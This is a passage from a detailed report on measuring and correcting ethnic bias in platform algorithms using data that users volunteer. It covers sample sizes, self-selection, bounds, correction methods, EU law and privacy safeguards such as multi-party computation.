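Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of answers needed. Let a be the majority's rate, b the minority's rate and s the minority's share of the answers. For 80% power at the 5% level,

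answers needed = 7.85 × [a(1 − a)/(1 − s) + b(1 − b)/s] / (a − b)².

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect rates of 20% and 15% when the minority provides 5% of the answers, a platform needs

7.85 × (0.16/0.95 + 0.1275/0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 8,535 answers,

of which about 430 come from minority users. If 20% of users consent, the platform has to ask about 43,000 people. A common variant of the test, which calculates random error as if both groups had the same rate, needs about 490 minority answers and 49,000 requests.

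The size of the gap makes an enormous difference:

| Majority's and minority's rates | Minority answers needed | Users to ask at 20% consent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 77 | 7,700 |
| 20% and 15% | 427 | 43,000 |
| 20% and 18% | 3,060 | 306,000 |

A large job site could manage all of these, but an app the size of Breeze, with 30,000 active users, could reliably detect only fairly large gaps if its minority were this small.

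Most of the majority's answers add very little. If the platform could choose whom to ask, about 950 majority answers and 850 minority answers would be enough to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 15%. Singh and colleagues' calculation of the best split assumes that auditors can sample each group separately, but a platform can't, because it doesn't know who belongs to which group until they answer.

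A test that finds no significant gap does not prove the algorithm is fair. Even a test with 80% power misses a gap of the size it was designed to detect one time in five. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company testing its own system might reverse the burden of proof, so that it must show any gap is below a tolerated level. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops tests against such a tolerance, but leaves missing data on ethnicity and other protected characteristics to future research.

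Collecting more answers reduces random error but not the error caused by self-selection. In the false alarm, asking ten times as many users would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 11%.

### Comparing volunteers with all users

Like Breeze, any platform can compare volunteers with all users on the outcomes it already records. Suppose 20% of majority users volunteer in the hidden-gap example. Of the 2,004 volunteers, 20% are then favoured, compared with 18% of all users. This difference is a sign that outcomes and consent are linked, but it does not show in which group.

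If the platform also has a reliable estimate of how many of its users belong to the minority, it can go further. Across all users, 8,000m + 2,000n = 1,800, where m is the majority's rate and n the minority's. If the majority's volunteers are representative, they supply m = 20%, so

n = (1,800 − 1,600) / 2,000 = 10%.

The minority's own volunteers suggest 19.8%, so the platform can see that something is wrong.

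This check works best for detecting large distortions, because an error of one percentage point in the majority's rate produces an error of four points in the minority's. With 1,600 majority volunteers, the random error in the majority's rate is about two points either way. The platform also needs to know the minority's share of its users, which a national census does not provide.

Another check uses a characteristic that the platform knows for everyone, such as gender. A job site could compare the odds ratio between men and women among volunteers with the one for all users. A large difference would cast doubt on the volunteers' results for ethnicity, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because women and ethnic minorities may have different reasons for refusing. *The Raine study had no evidence of significant perinatal selection bias* made a similar comparison for Australian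 families that researchers had followed for two decades. It found no significant difference between the participants and the general population in the strength of known medical associations.

### Weighting

Weighting gives more influence to the kinds of users who rarely volunteer. Suppose that active users are more likely to be favoured and also more likely to consent:

| | Majority: favoured / all | Minority: favoured / all | Consent | Weight |
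|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,500 / 6,000 | 125 / 500 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Less active users | 100 / 2,000 | 75 / 1,500 | 8% | 12.5 |

The true rates are 20% and 10%. If consent depends only on activity, the rates among volunteers are 23.8% and 17.5%, because active users are overrepresented. Each active volunteer represents 2.5 users and each less active volunteer represents 12.5, so weighting the volunteers by these numbers recovers the true rates.

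This weighting makes the estimate less precise. The sample has 320 minority volunteers, but the 120 less active ones are weighted so heavily that the estimate is only about as precise as one from 200 equally weighted answers.

Weighting assumes that, among users with the same known characteristics, outcomes affect consent in the same way in every ethnic group. That assumption fails here, so weighting can't reveal the hidden gap. If the platform weights those volunteers so that 18% are favoured, as among all users, both groups come out at about 18%. Favoured volunteers get the same weight whatever their ethnicity, so the weights can't correct a pattern that exists only in the minority.

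LinkedIn tried to correct its survey data with a related method that estimates each member's probability of answering. According to Osoba and colleagues, the corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately. The company would also have had to adjust the method for every algorithm it tested, and it rejected the method. For a platform that only wants to know whether a group is at a disadvantage, getting the direction right would already be valuable.

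Filling in the missing ethnicities with estimates requires similar assumptions, and consent does not cover it for people who refused.

### Worst-case bounds

A platform can avoid assumptions about why people refuse by calculating the lowest and highest rates of favourable outcomes consistent with its data. For the minority's lowest rate, it assumes that as many as possible of the minority users who did not answer were unfavoured. For the highest, it assumes that as many as possible were favoured.

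Suppose again that 1,600 of 8,000 majority users and 200 of 2,000 minority users are favoured, and that the volunteers happen to be perfectly representative. The platform knows the size of each group and every user's outcome, but not the ethnicity of those who did not answer. Ignoring random error, the bounds are:

| Share of users who answer | Minority's possible rate | Majority's rate if the minority's is highest |
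|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 90% | 0% |
| 20% | 2% to 74% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% to 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% to 18% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% to 14% | 19% |

The bounds rule out equal treatment only when more than 90% of users answer, even though the minority's true rate is half the majority's. A voluntary survey of a platform's users is unlikely to reach that response rate. *Co-designing for Compliance* recommends bounds as a conservative option but acknowledges that they may be too wide to act on.

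Extra information can narrow the bounds on a disparity. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) calculates the narrowest possible bounds when auditors have only proxies for a protected characteristic. It finds that proxies alone generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, so any single estimate depends on strong assumptions. The same is true of data from volunteers, and publishing the bounds beside the estimate would show readers how much it depends on those assumptions.

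### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong self-selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Jiang and Ding describe a simple method by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. The analyst chooses a plausible value for the distortion from self-selection, then divides the observed odds ratio and both ends of its confidence interval by it.

Suppose an algorithm favours 20% of 1,600 majority volunteers and 10% of 400 minority volunteers. The odds ratio is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.63. For self-selection to explain the whole gap, it would have to distort the odds ratio by a factor of 0.44. If majority users' consent did not depend on outcomes, unfavoured minority users would have to be 2.25 times as likely to volunteer as favoured ones. A ratio of about 1.6 would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant.

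Whether a factor of 1.6 is plausible is a specific question, but answering it takes judgement. A platform might reasonably doubt that figure if its users can't see their own outcomes and it asked them to volunteer at a neutral time. The figure is easy to believe for rejected job applicants who suspect discrimination.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* applies the same idea to American medical records. Statisticians had filled in the ethnicity in 23,182 of the 94,421 records. The study repeatedly replaced these values with simulated ones to find the mildest pattern that would make the difference between ethnic groups insignificant, so that readers could judge whether such a pattern was realistic. Platforms that test for bias with volunteers could easily do the same, and their results would be much more informative than a single figure.

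### Follow-up sampling

The most direct remedy is to collect answers from some of the people who did not respond. *Factors Associated With Non-participation in Cohort Studies* (Iwasaki, 2015) discusses a Japanese health study in which researchers contacted non-participants by post and telephone to compare their disease rates with those of participants.

In the hidden gap, about 8,000 of the 10,000 users do not answer. Suppose the platform picks 1,000 of them at random, contacts them personally and gets an answer from everyone. About 200 belong to the minority, of whom only 15 are favoured. Each person in the follow-up stands for eight, so the corrected rate is

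(80 + 8 × 15) / (404 + 8 × 200) ≈ 10%,

which is the true rate. The follow-up can be fairly small because a random sample of non-respondents provides exactly the information that the volunteers lack.

In practice, many of those 1,000 users would ignore the second request too, and the platform would have to assume that those who answered resembled the rest. The platform also should not press users who chose No, so the sample will always lack the people who object most firmly.

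A platform can still compare people who answered at once with those who needed a reminder. If the gap between ethnic groups is similar in both, self-selection is less likely to explain it.

### False answers

Some volunteers may give a false ethnicity as a joke, as a protest or to finish quickly. These answers distort the results most when majority users claim to belong to a small minority. Suppose 9,500 majority users and 500 minority users answer, with true rates of 20% and 10%. If 5% of the majority users falsely claim to belong to the minority, 475 of the 975 apparent minority users are from the majority. The apparent minority's rate is then 14.9%, so the measured gap is about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

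False answers about ethnicity that are unrelated to outcomes make groups look more alike, so they tend to hide discrimination. If people with bad outcomes are more likely to give false answers, the errors can either hide or exaggerate discrimination.

False answers can be a serious problem in paid surveys. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that "bogus respondents" in online polls that anyone can join disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 comparison, errors for these groups were on average almost twice as large as for the whole population. Existing users who are asked without payment have much less reason to lie, which is an argument against offering money for answers.

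Filtering out false answers is also difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods, one of which, matching respondents to voter records, increased error because it removed genuine respondents. A platform could instead ask a random subset of volunteers, with their consent, the same question again a few months later to estimate how often answers change, although this would not catch people who lie consistently.

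Honest answers can also differ from other records of the same person's ethnicity, and they do so more often for some groups than for others. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports an American survey in which observers agreed with 98% of people who identified as White and 96% of those who identified as Black, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. An audit that mixes users' own answers with other people's impressions would therefore be least reliable for some of the smallest groups.

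### Broad and narrow ethnic categories

Combining all minorities into one category makes the sample larger but can hide discrimination. If the algorithm favours 30% of one minority and 10% of another of the same size, the combined rate is 20%, the same as the majority's in the examples above. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) found that this happens with real data. It analysed 418,000 visits to American emergency departments and divided the usual broad racial groups into 26 narrower ones. Medical risk scores performed significantly differently for groups that hospitals often record under a single label, such as Indian and Chinese patients, typically recorded as "Asian".

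Testing for bias between narrow categories requires many more answers. For one test, which compares people next to each other in a ranking, LinkedIn merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. Osoba and colleagues explain that keeping all six categories would have required enough data on each of 15 pairs of groups.

A group below a certain size can't provide statistically convincing evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "resolution limit". If an algorithm rejects 90% of all users, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result counts as significant. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection would all be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time. For small groups, the paper uses a method that shows how uncertain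 the result is by giving a range of plausible gaps.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 26 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 74% chance of at least one false alarm even if the algorithm treats everyone equally. A platform should therefore choose its main comparisons before it looks at the results and use a stricter threshold for the rest. It can ask a detailed question about ethnicity, test the combined minority first, and then test each group that has enough volunteers. If a group has only 20 volunteers, it is more accurate to report "not enough data" than "no bias found".

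## Using volunteered data to correct an algorithm

Bias detection measures a gap between groups, such as a difference of 10 percentage points. Bias correction changes the data, the model or its outputs to shrink that gap, so it affects every user the algorithm ranks, including those who never stated their ethnicity. Mistakes also matter more at this stage. If the gap appears only because of who chose to volunteer their data, correcting it will make the algorithm treat the groups unequally.

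Some correction methods use ethnicity data only during model training. Others require each user's ethnicity whenever the algorithm makes a decision, and a platform that relies on consent will almost never have this data for everyone.

### What each method needs

*FairRF* (2026), a paper on software fairness, divides correction methods in the standard way, into those that change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs.

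Reweighting changes the training data. Suppose a job site trains its ranking system to predict which candidates employers will invite to an interview, and 1,000 past candidates have volunteered their ethnicity. Employers invited 320 of the 800 majority candidates (40%) and 40 of the 200 minority candidates (20%), which is 36% overall. Engineers then give each record the weight

weight = number expected at the overall rate / actual number.

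At the overall invitation rate of 36%, employers would have invited 72 minority candidates instead of 40, so each invited minority candidate gets a weight of 72/40 = 1.8. Those not invited get a weight of 128/160 = 0.8. Majority candidates get 0.9 if they were invited and about 1.07 if they were not. In the weighted data, both groups have the same invitation rate of 36%.

The site can't calculate weights for candidates who didn't answer. If a representative 20% of each group volunteers and the site trains on everyone, the gap in its training data only falls from 20 points to 16. It could train on volunteers alone but would lose four-fifths of its data.

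A fairness constraint changes the training process. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors, whereas constrained training looks for the lowest value of

error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ determines how much the gap counts. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and has a gap of 10 points, while another is wrong in 11% and has a gap of 3 points. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the second 0.11 + 0.015 = 0.125, so training prefers the second. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) notes that making a model fairer generally makes its predictions less accurate, and that correction methods look for the best trade-off.

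This method works well with data collected by consent, because the site can calculate the error from all users and the gap between ethnic groups from volunteers only. It doesn't have to guess anyone's ethnicity.

Group thresholds change the outputs of a finished model. A site might show majority candidates near the top of the results if they score at least 70, and minority candidates if they score at least 64. Volunteers' answers could help the site choose the 64 threshold, but it can only apply that threshold to people whose ethnicity it knows.

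| Method | Ethnicity data for training or tuning | Ethnicity data for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | For every record that gets a weight | None |
| Fairness constraint | For a sample large enough to measure the gap | None |
| Group thresholds | For a sample large enough to choose the thresholds | For every user |

Some corrections, such as the mutual recommendations suggested for Breeze, use no ethnicity data. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking what the model predicts. For example, a model that predicts healthcare costs will underestimate the needs of people who have had poor access to care. Similarly, a job site that predicts which candidates employers will invite may reproduce employers' prejudices, and could choose a different target. The site would then use volunteers' answers only to test whether the new version had a smaller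 gap.

### Experiments with partly labelled data

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) tested a correction method with group labels for all, some or none of the training data. One dataset contained photos of faces and the other contained pairs of sentences. The gap in this table is the equalised odds difference, which measures how far true and false positive rates differ between groups.

| Group labels in training | Faces: gap | Faces: accuracy | Sentences: gap | Sentences: accuracy |
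|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.6 | 95.8% | 12.5 | 82.6% |
| None | 7.3 | 95.8% | 8.1 | 82.5% |
| Some | 5.6 | 95.9% | 6.2 | 82.6% |
| All | 3.8 | 95.9% | 4.7 | 82.6% |

Partial labels achieved about three-quarters of the improvement of full labels on faces, and four-fifths on sentences. However, the groups compared were people with and without blond hair, and sentences with and without a negation, not racial groups. A further experiment, on detecting hate speech, did concern race. With partial labels, the gap between African Americans and others fell from 20.1 to 11.2 in one language model, but only from 26.5 to 24.4 in another.

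FairNet includes a detector that estimates whether each new case belongs to the minority, and corrects only the cases that probably do. On a job site, this would mean estimating the ethnicity of every candidate, which the volunteers' consent can't cover. The site could instead apply the correction to everyone. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the detector, accuracy on faces fell from 95.9% to 94.1%, while the gap narrowed slightly, from 5.6 to 5.3. The results for sentences were similar. Losing less than two points of accuracy seems reasonable if it avoids guessing people's ethnicity.

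*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) tests how missing group labels affect a method that condenses a large training set into a small artificial one while trying to represent groups fairly. The researchers kept 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% or 5% of the labels. Accuracy and fairness both declined as they removed labels, but even at 5% the results were less biased than those of ordinary condensing. On one image dataset, the decline was steepest below 25%, a share that a voluntary survey could easily fail to reach.

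This method also predicts missing group labels. It sorts records into clusters and assigns each cluster to the group most common among its labelled members. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes many other methods that predict missing labels, and warns that they can stop working well when a large share of labels is missing. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which corrects an AI assistant for medical images, needs no group labels after training, but proposes predicting any that are missing during training. A platform that wants to rely on consent alone cannot predict missing labels, however well these methods perform.

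In the experiment with condensed data, researchers decided which labels to hide. Users on a platform make that decision themselves, for reasons that may be related to how the algorithm treats them, so a platform would probably get worse results from the same number of volunteers.

### A lower threshold for volunteers only

A platform could try applying group thresholds only to users who consent. Suppose a job site has 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority candidates, and 400 of the minority candidates consent. Lowering their threshold from 70 to 64 doubles the share who appear near the top.

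| | Candidates | Near the top before | Near the top after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Minority, consented | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
| Minority, did not consent | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 160 (10%) |

The correction closes the gap for volunteers, but the minority's overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%. Two minority candidates who score 66 now get different results only because one disclosed their ethnicity.

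The table also assumes that the site can add 40 places. If it has only 1,800 places, it must raise the general threshold until 40 other candidates drop out. About 36 of these would be majority candidates and 4 would be minority candidates who did not consent, in proportion to their numbers. Minority candidates who refused would then be worse off than before the correction, so it would be very hard to argue that those who consented did so freely.

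Majority candidates also have an incentive to lie. One who scores 66 can reach the top by claiming to belong to the minority, and the site could check this claim only by collecting even more sensitive data.

People who withhold data can be disadvantaged even without separate thresholds. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) studied models that use optional information, such as data from a health insurer's fitness app. It found that predictions for people who didn't share could be almost 20% worse than their other data justified, because the model treated not sharing as information about them.

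The paper's solution is to base a non-sharer's prediction on everyone with the same basic characteristics. In its invented data, three customers live in the same state and have the same insurance plan. Two share their fitness data and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat, while the third does not share and costs $64,000. A model that learned from non-sharers alone would predict $64,000 for the next non-sharer. The proposed rule would predict the average of all three, $24,000. This would stop a job site from penalising people for not volunteering their data, but it wouldn't give them the lower threshold.

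*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes showing people how disclosing a characteristic would change the prediction made about them before they decide whether to disclose it. This would make consent better informed. But if a job site told candidates that stating their ethnicity would rank them higher in the results, their consent would hardly be free.

### What the consent request has to cover

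Consent to measuring discrimination doesn't cover correcting the algorithm unless the consent request included that purpose. The fictional Example Jobs BV asked to use candidates' answers "for this check", so it would need new consent to retrain its ranking system with them. It also promised not to use the answers to rank anyone, which rules out setting different score thresholds for different ethnic groups.

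Van Bekkum interprets the GDPR's purpose limitation principle as requiring a provider to specify which correction techniques it will use and why those techniques need sensitive data. A request could do this in plain language: "If we find a disadvantage, we would also like to use your answer to retrain the system. The new system will not use anyone's ethnic origin when it ranks candidates." This request should have its own Yes and No boxes.

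### Automated decisions under Article 22(4)

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

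Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for solely automated decisions based on special-category data. They are allowed only if the person has given explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) or a law on substantial public interest applies under Article 9(2)(g). In either case, the organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place.

A ranking may count as a decision even if an employer makes the final choice. Weerts and colleagues describe the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a credit score because it played an important role in a bank's lending decisions. Article 22 could also apply to a job site's ranking if employers rarely look beyond the first page of results. A dating app's daily suggestions are less likely to have a serious enough effect for Article 22 to apply.

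Group thresholds fall under Article 22(4) when the decision is significant enough, because the outcome depends directly on ethnicity. The site would need explicit consent from each person whose ethnicity it used. Article 4a of the AI Act might provide the public interest exception instead, but it requires the site to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and the site would need the data for as long as it used group thresholds.

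A model is easier to defend if engineers train it with ethnicity data but don't give it that data when it ranks candidates, because its decisions then rest on other features. Some of these features may still reveal ethnicity indirectly, so the platform can't entirely rule out an objection under Article 22(4).

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft seemed to have dropped them. The changes are not yet law, so the existing article still applies.

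### When a correction may itself be discrimination

Group thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their ethnicity, which looks like direct discrimination. A platform could defend them as positive discrimination, but would then face the Court of Justice's strict limits on preferential treatment. Three cases on gender show how the Court applies them:

- In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men.
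- In *Marschall*, it accepted priority for equally qualified women because an individual man's circumstances could still tip the balance.
- In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be hired over a better-qualified man.

A threshold of 64 for one group and 70 for another resembles the policy in *Abrahamsson* if the scores accurately measure qualifications. Weerts and colleagues think a tiebreaker might be lawful, for example if an employer treated candidates within 0.05 points of each other as equally qualified. Even then, someone would have to consider individual circumstances, so a fully automatic tiebreaker would probably be unlawful.

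The argument changes if the scores are biased. A model trained on prejudiced hiring decisions gives majority candidates an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage does not favour the minority. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that it must generally be possible to modify a selection procedure, including its raw scores, if it would otherwise cause unjustified discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of Breeze. This reasoning is persuasive, but the platform needs evidence that the scores are biased, and a gap between groups doesn't prove that.

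Both papers consider corrections during training easier to justify than separate thresholds for each group. Giving minority records more influence can improve predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else. But if the groups actually differ in the outcome the model predicts, forcing equal selection rates creates what Weerts and colleagues call "hidden" quotas. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* warns that changes before or during training can overcorrect, while adjusting a ranking afterwards has a precisely defined result.

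*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that existing methods often help the disadvantaged group while significantly harming the privileged one. Across 32 prediction tasks, its method avoided this harm by correcting predictions only for the disadvantaged group. The method requires knowing each person's group at decision time, and it can't protect everyone when places are limited.

A fairness constraint is therefore usually the best option for a platform with volunteers' data. The platform should test the retrained model on volunteers whose answers it did not use for training, and check whether accuracy has fallen for either group.

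### Withdrawal after training

Once a user has withdrawn consent, a site can no longer use their answer to train new models. It is less clear whether the site must also change a model it has already trained. That depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data about the user. A ranking model that used thousands of answers only to measure a gap between groups probably reveals nothing about any individual user, but a large model that can reproduce individual training records may still contain that user's data.

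When someone withdraws consent, the safest solution is to retrain the model without that person's answer. A site that retrains every month can do this with little extra work by using only answers for which it still has consent. If retraining takes a lot of computation, engineers may be able to use one of the methods Leemann and colleagues mention for updating a model without retraining all of it. The site would then have to verify that the update had removed the influence of the person's answer.

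Article 4a's deletion rule makes regular retraining difficult. Ruohonen's *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) identified the same problem in the original AI Act. If users consent, a site can keep their answers for the period stated in its request and use them each time it retrains, unless they withdraw consent.

Withdrawing consent has a much more immediate effect if the site uses group thresholds. A minority candidate who scores 66 would disappear from the top of employers' results as soon as they withdrew, and might well leave their ethnicity on file for that reason alone.

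## Privacy risks and technical safeguards

Records that link volunteers' ethnicity to how an algorithm treated them can harm people even if the platform obtained valid consent and had a good reason for collecting the data. Having an independent body hold the data can reduce the risk, as can two mathematical techniques. Multi-party computation lets organisations calculate group rates without any of them seeing the others' data, and differential privacy adds random noise to the results so that they reveal little about any one person.

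### What can go wrong

In 2023, attackers broke into customer accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe by trying passwords that customers had reused from other websites. The attack had begun by April, but the company did not start a full investigation until October, when an employee found the stolen data advertised on Reddit, according to *23andMe fined for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025), a statement by the ICO, the UK's data protection authority. The breach affected 155,592 people in the UK, and the ICO fined the company £2.31 million.

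Biometric Update's *UK regulator fines 23andMe over massive genetic data breach* reports that sellers appeared to have grouped some of the stolen data by ethnicity, and that some of their offers targeted Jewish people and families. Ethnicity answers stolen from a job site would be just as easy to sort, and the people affected could not change their ancestry the way they could change a stolen password.

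A platform could also reuse the answers itself, for example to target advertisements. EU law prohibits this even with users' consent, but users can't see whether a platform complies. They may particularly distrust companies that depend on advertising revenue. In June 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and announced steps to distribute advertisements more equitably (Meta, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, 2023). That case did not concern answers collected for a bias test.

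Governments may want the data too. US federal agencies agreed to share Medicaid data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Medicaid is health insurance for people on low incomes, and the agencies had indicated for years that they would use its data only for health coverage, according to Manatt's *Court Blocks Medicaid Data From Being Used for Immigration Enforcement*. The journalist Joseph Cox quotes the agreement, which lists "ethnicity and race" alongside names and addresses.

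More than 20 state attorneys general sued, and in December 2025 a judge allowed ICE to receive a narrower set of details from those states, such as home addresses and immigration status. Court filings from July 2026 revealed that ICE had nevertheless given the analytics company Palantir Medicaid data that ICE should not have had, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). A European platform operates under different laws, but its consent form can't bind a future government either, so the best protection is to delete the data before a government seeks it.

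Even published totals can expose someone in a small group. Suppose a platform reports that 12 of its users in one town are Roma and that its algorithm favoured 3 of them. One user then withdraws consent, and the next report gives totals of 11 and 2. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this person is Roma and that the algorithm favoured them. Security researchers call this a differencing attack.

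Some people object to being classified at all. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet warn in *Fairness versus Privacy* that inaccurate data can misrepresent both individuals and their social groups. A user with one Surinamese and one Dutch parent may find that no option on a short list fits. LinkedIn's use of temporary probabilities spares people a permanent label, but the company still makes estimates about them that they may not want. Encryption doesn't address this objection, because even a perfectly secure database sorts people into categories.

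### An independent data holder

The simplest safeguard is to keep the answers away from the platform. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet describe how a neutral body, such as a national statistics office, could hold the sensitive data, run the bias analysis on its own premises and share only the results. People tend to trust such bodies more than companies, and consent allows this design more easily than Article 4a does.

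Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, point out two drawbacks of having an independent body test companies' models for discrimination. Users have to reveal their ethnicity to that body, and somebody could steal the data from it. Companies also have to show it their models, which they may refuse to do for commercial reasons. The paper proposes that users split their answers so that neither the company nor the independent body can read them.

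### A worked example of multi-party computation

Suppose six users of a platform agree to take part in a test. The code 1 means a user belongs to an ethnic minority, and 0 means they belong to the majority. All calculations are modulo 1,000, so only the remainder after dividing by 1,000 counts. For example, 1,001 becomes 1, and −733 becomes 267.

User A's code is 1. A program in A's browser picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 734, and sends it to the independent body. The program sends the platform 267, which is 1 − 734 modulo 1,000. The other users' browsers do the same with their own codes and random numbers.

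| User | Favoured by the algorithm | Code (known only to the user) | Platform's share | Independent body's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 267 | 734 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 785 | 215 |
| C | No | 1 | 93 | 908 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 538 | 462 |
| E | No | 1 | 950 | 51 |
| F | No | 0 | 360 | 640 |

Neither share reveals anything on its own. The platform would also have received 267 if A's code were 0 and the random number were 733, and the browser was exactly as likely to pick 733 as 734.

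To count the minority users, each side adds up its own column. The platform gets 2,993, which is 993 modulo 1,000, and the independent body gets 3,010, which is 10 modulo 1,000. They exchange only these totals. The sum is 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000, so three of the six users belong to the minority.

The platform and the independent body then repeat the sum for the favoured users, A, B and D. The platform's shares add up to 590 and the independent body's to 411. Together they make 1,001, which reduces to 1. The algorithm therefore favoured one of the three minority users and two of the three majority users, and neither organisation has seen anyone's code.

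Real systems use far larger numbers. Kilbertus and colleagues calculate modulo 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion. In the example, the platform also has to tell the independent body which users it favoured, at least under pseudonyms. More complex protocols encrypt the outcomes as well. In LinkedIn's system, the team with the ethnicity estimates can add up encrypted outcomes but cannot read them.

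Organisations already use multi-party computation to measure inequality. For example, the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which He and colleagues mention, uses it to compare wages by gender and race without requiring any participant to reveal private information.

*Co-designing for Compliance* tested a version for recruitment at InfoJobs, a large Spanish job site. The test covered almost 1.8 million applications from 687,638 candidates and ran in about 46 minutes. But InfoJobs used age and gender, which are not special-category data, and itself simulated the independent body. The test therefore shows that the calculations are practical on a large scale, but not that candidates would volunteer their ethnicity or that a suitable independent body exists.

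### What collusion and small groups still expose

The platform and the independent body can recover every answer by adding their shares together. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the two won't collude, and note that guarding against collusion would require more sophisticated protocols. The risk depends heavily on who the parties are. A university would risk its reputation by colluding, whereas an auditing firm that the platform pays may find it harder to refuse. In LinkedIn's system, both parties are teams within the company, so the same managers are responsible for both.

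Splitting the data between two organisations protects it well against hackers, who would have to break into both, but less well against a government that has the power to demand records from each.

Multi-party computation also doesn't prevent the result itself from revealing a person's ethnicity. In the example, the platform could request the number of minority users in a group containing only user A. The answer, 1, would reveal that A belongs to a minority. The platform could learn the same thing less obviously by comparing the totals for two groups that differ only by A.

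The independent body therefore has to check each request and refuse those that are too narrow. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes and prohibits certain measurements for this reason. A minimum of, say, 50 people would stop the platform from asking about A alone, but the body also has to keep a record of earlier requests to prevent differencing.

### Meta's survey on Instagram

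In July 2022, Meta began showing a random selection of Instagram users in the United States an invitation to state their race or ethnicity. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. A user who clicks on the invitation receives a random identification number and goes to a website run by the polling company YouGov. YouGov sees the answer and the number, but not the Instagram account.
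2. YouGov splits each answer into shares and distributes them among outside institutions, including three universities. It deletes the original within 30 days.
3. Meta calculates a value for each respondent, such as the output of one of its models, encrypts it and sends it to the institutions with the random number.
4. The institutions add up the values for a racial or ethnic group, add some noise and return the encrypted total to Meta.

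Meta knows which account each random number belongs to, because it needs this link to supply the values. Instagram told users that none of the organisations could connect an answer to an account, which was true of each organisation separately. But if YouGov had given Meta the original answers before deleting them, Meta could have matched them to accounts immediately. Once YouGov had deleted its copies, anyone trying to recover an answer would have needed all of the shares.

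Meta said it might measure, for example, whether posts by people of certain races reached disproportionately many users, and whether its models worked equally well for different groups. It does not appear to have published any results. *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) lists many other projects from this period but doesn't mention the survey. The survey is therefore useful as a detailed design for collecting ethnicity data on a very large platform, but it provides no evidence about bias on Instagram.

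### Whether fairness is a pretext

The objection that bias testing could become a pretext for collecting sensitive data applies to consent as well as to the AI Act's exception. A company's request for data is hard to criticise when it appeals to fairness, and outsiders can rarely check what the company does with the answers. Meta is an obvious target for this suspicion because of its advertising business.

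American civil rights organisations had reasons to take the opposite view. Meta had commissioned an independent civil rights audit and presented the survey as a response to requests from campaigners and academics. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the survey in *Meta's Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (2022), arguing that technology platforms had ignored civil rights abuses for too long.

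The design also makes it less plausible in this case that the company is using discrimination testing as a pretext to collect ethnicity data for advertising. A company with that aim would be unlikely to pay a polling company and three universities to keep the answers from it. Suspicion is more reasonable when a platform could use such a design but insists on storing the answers itself.

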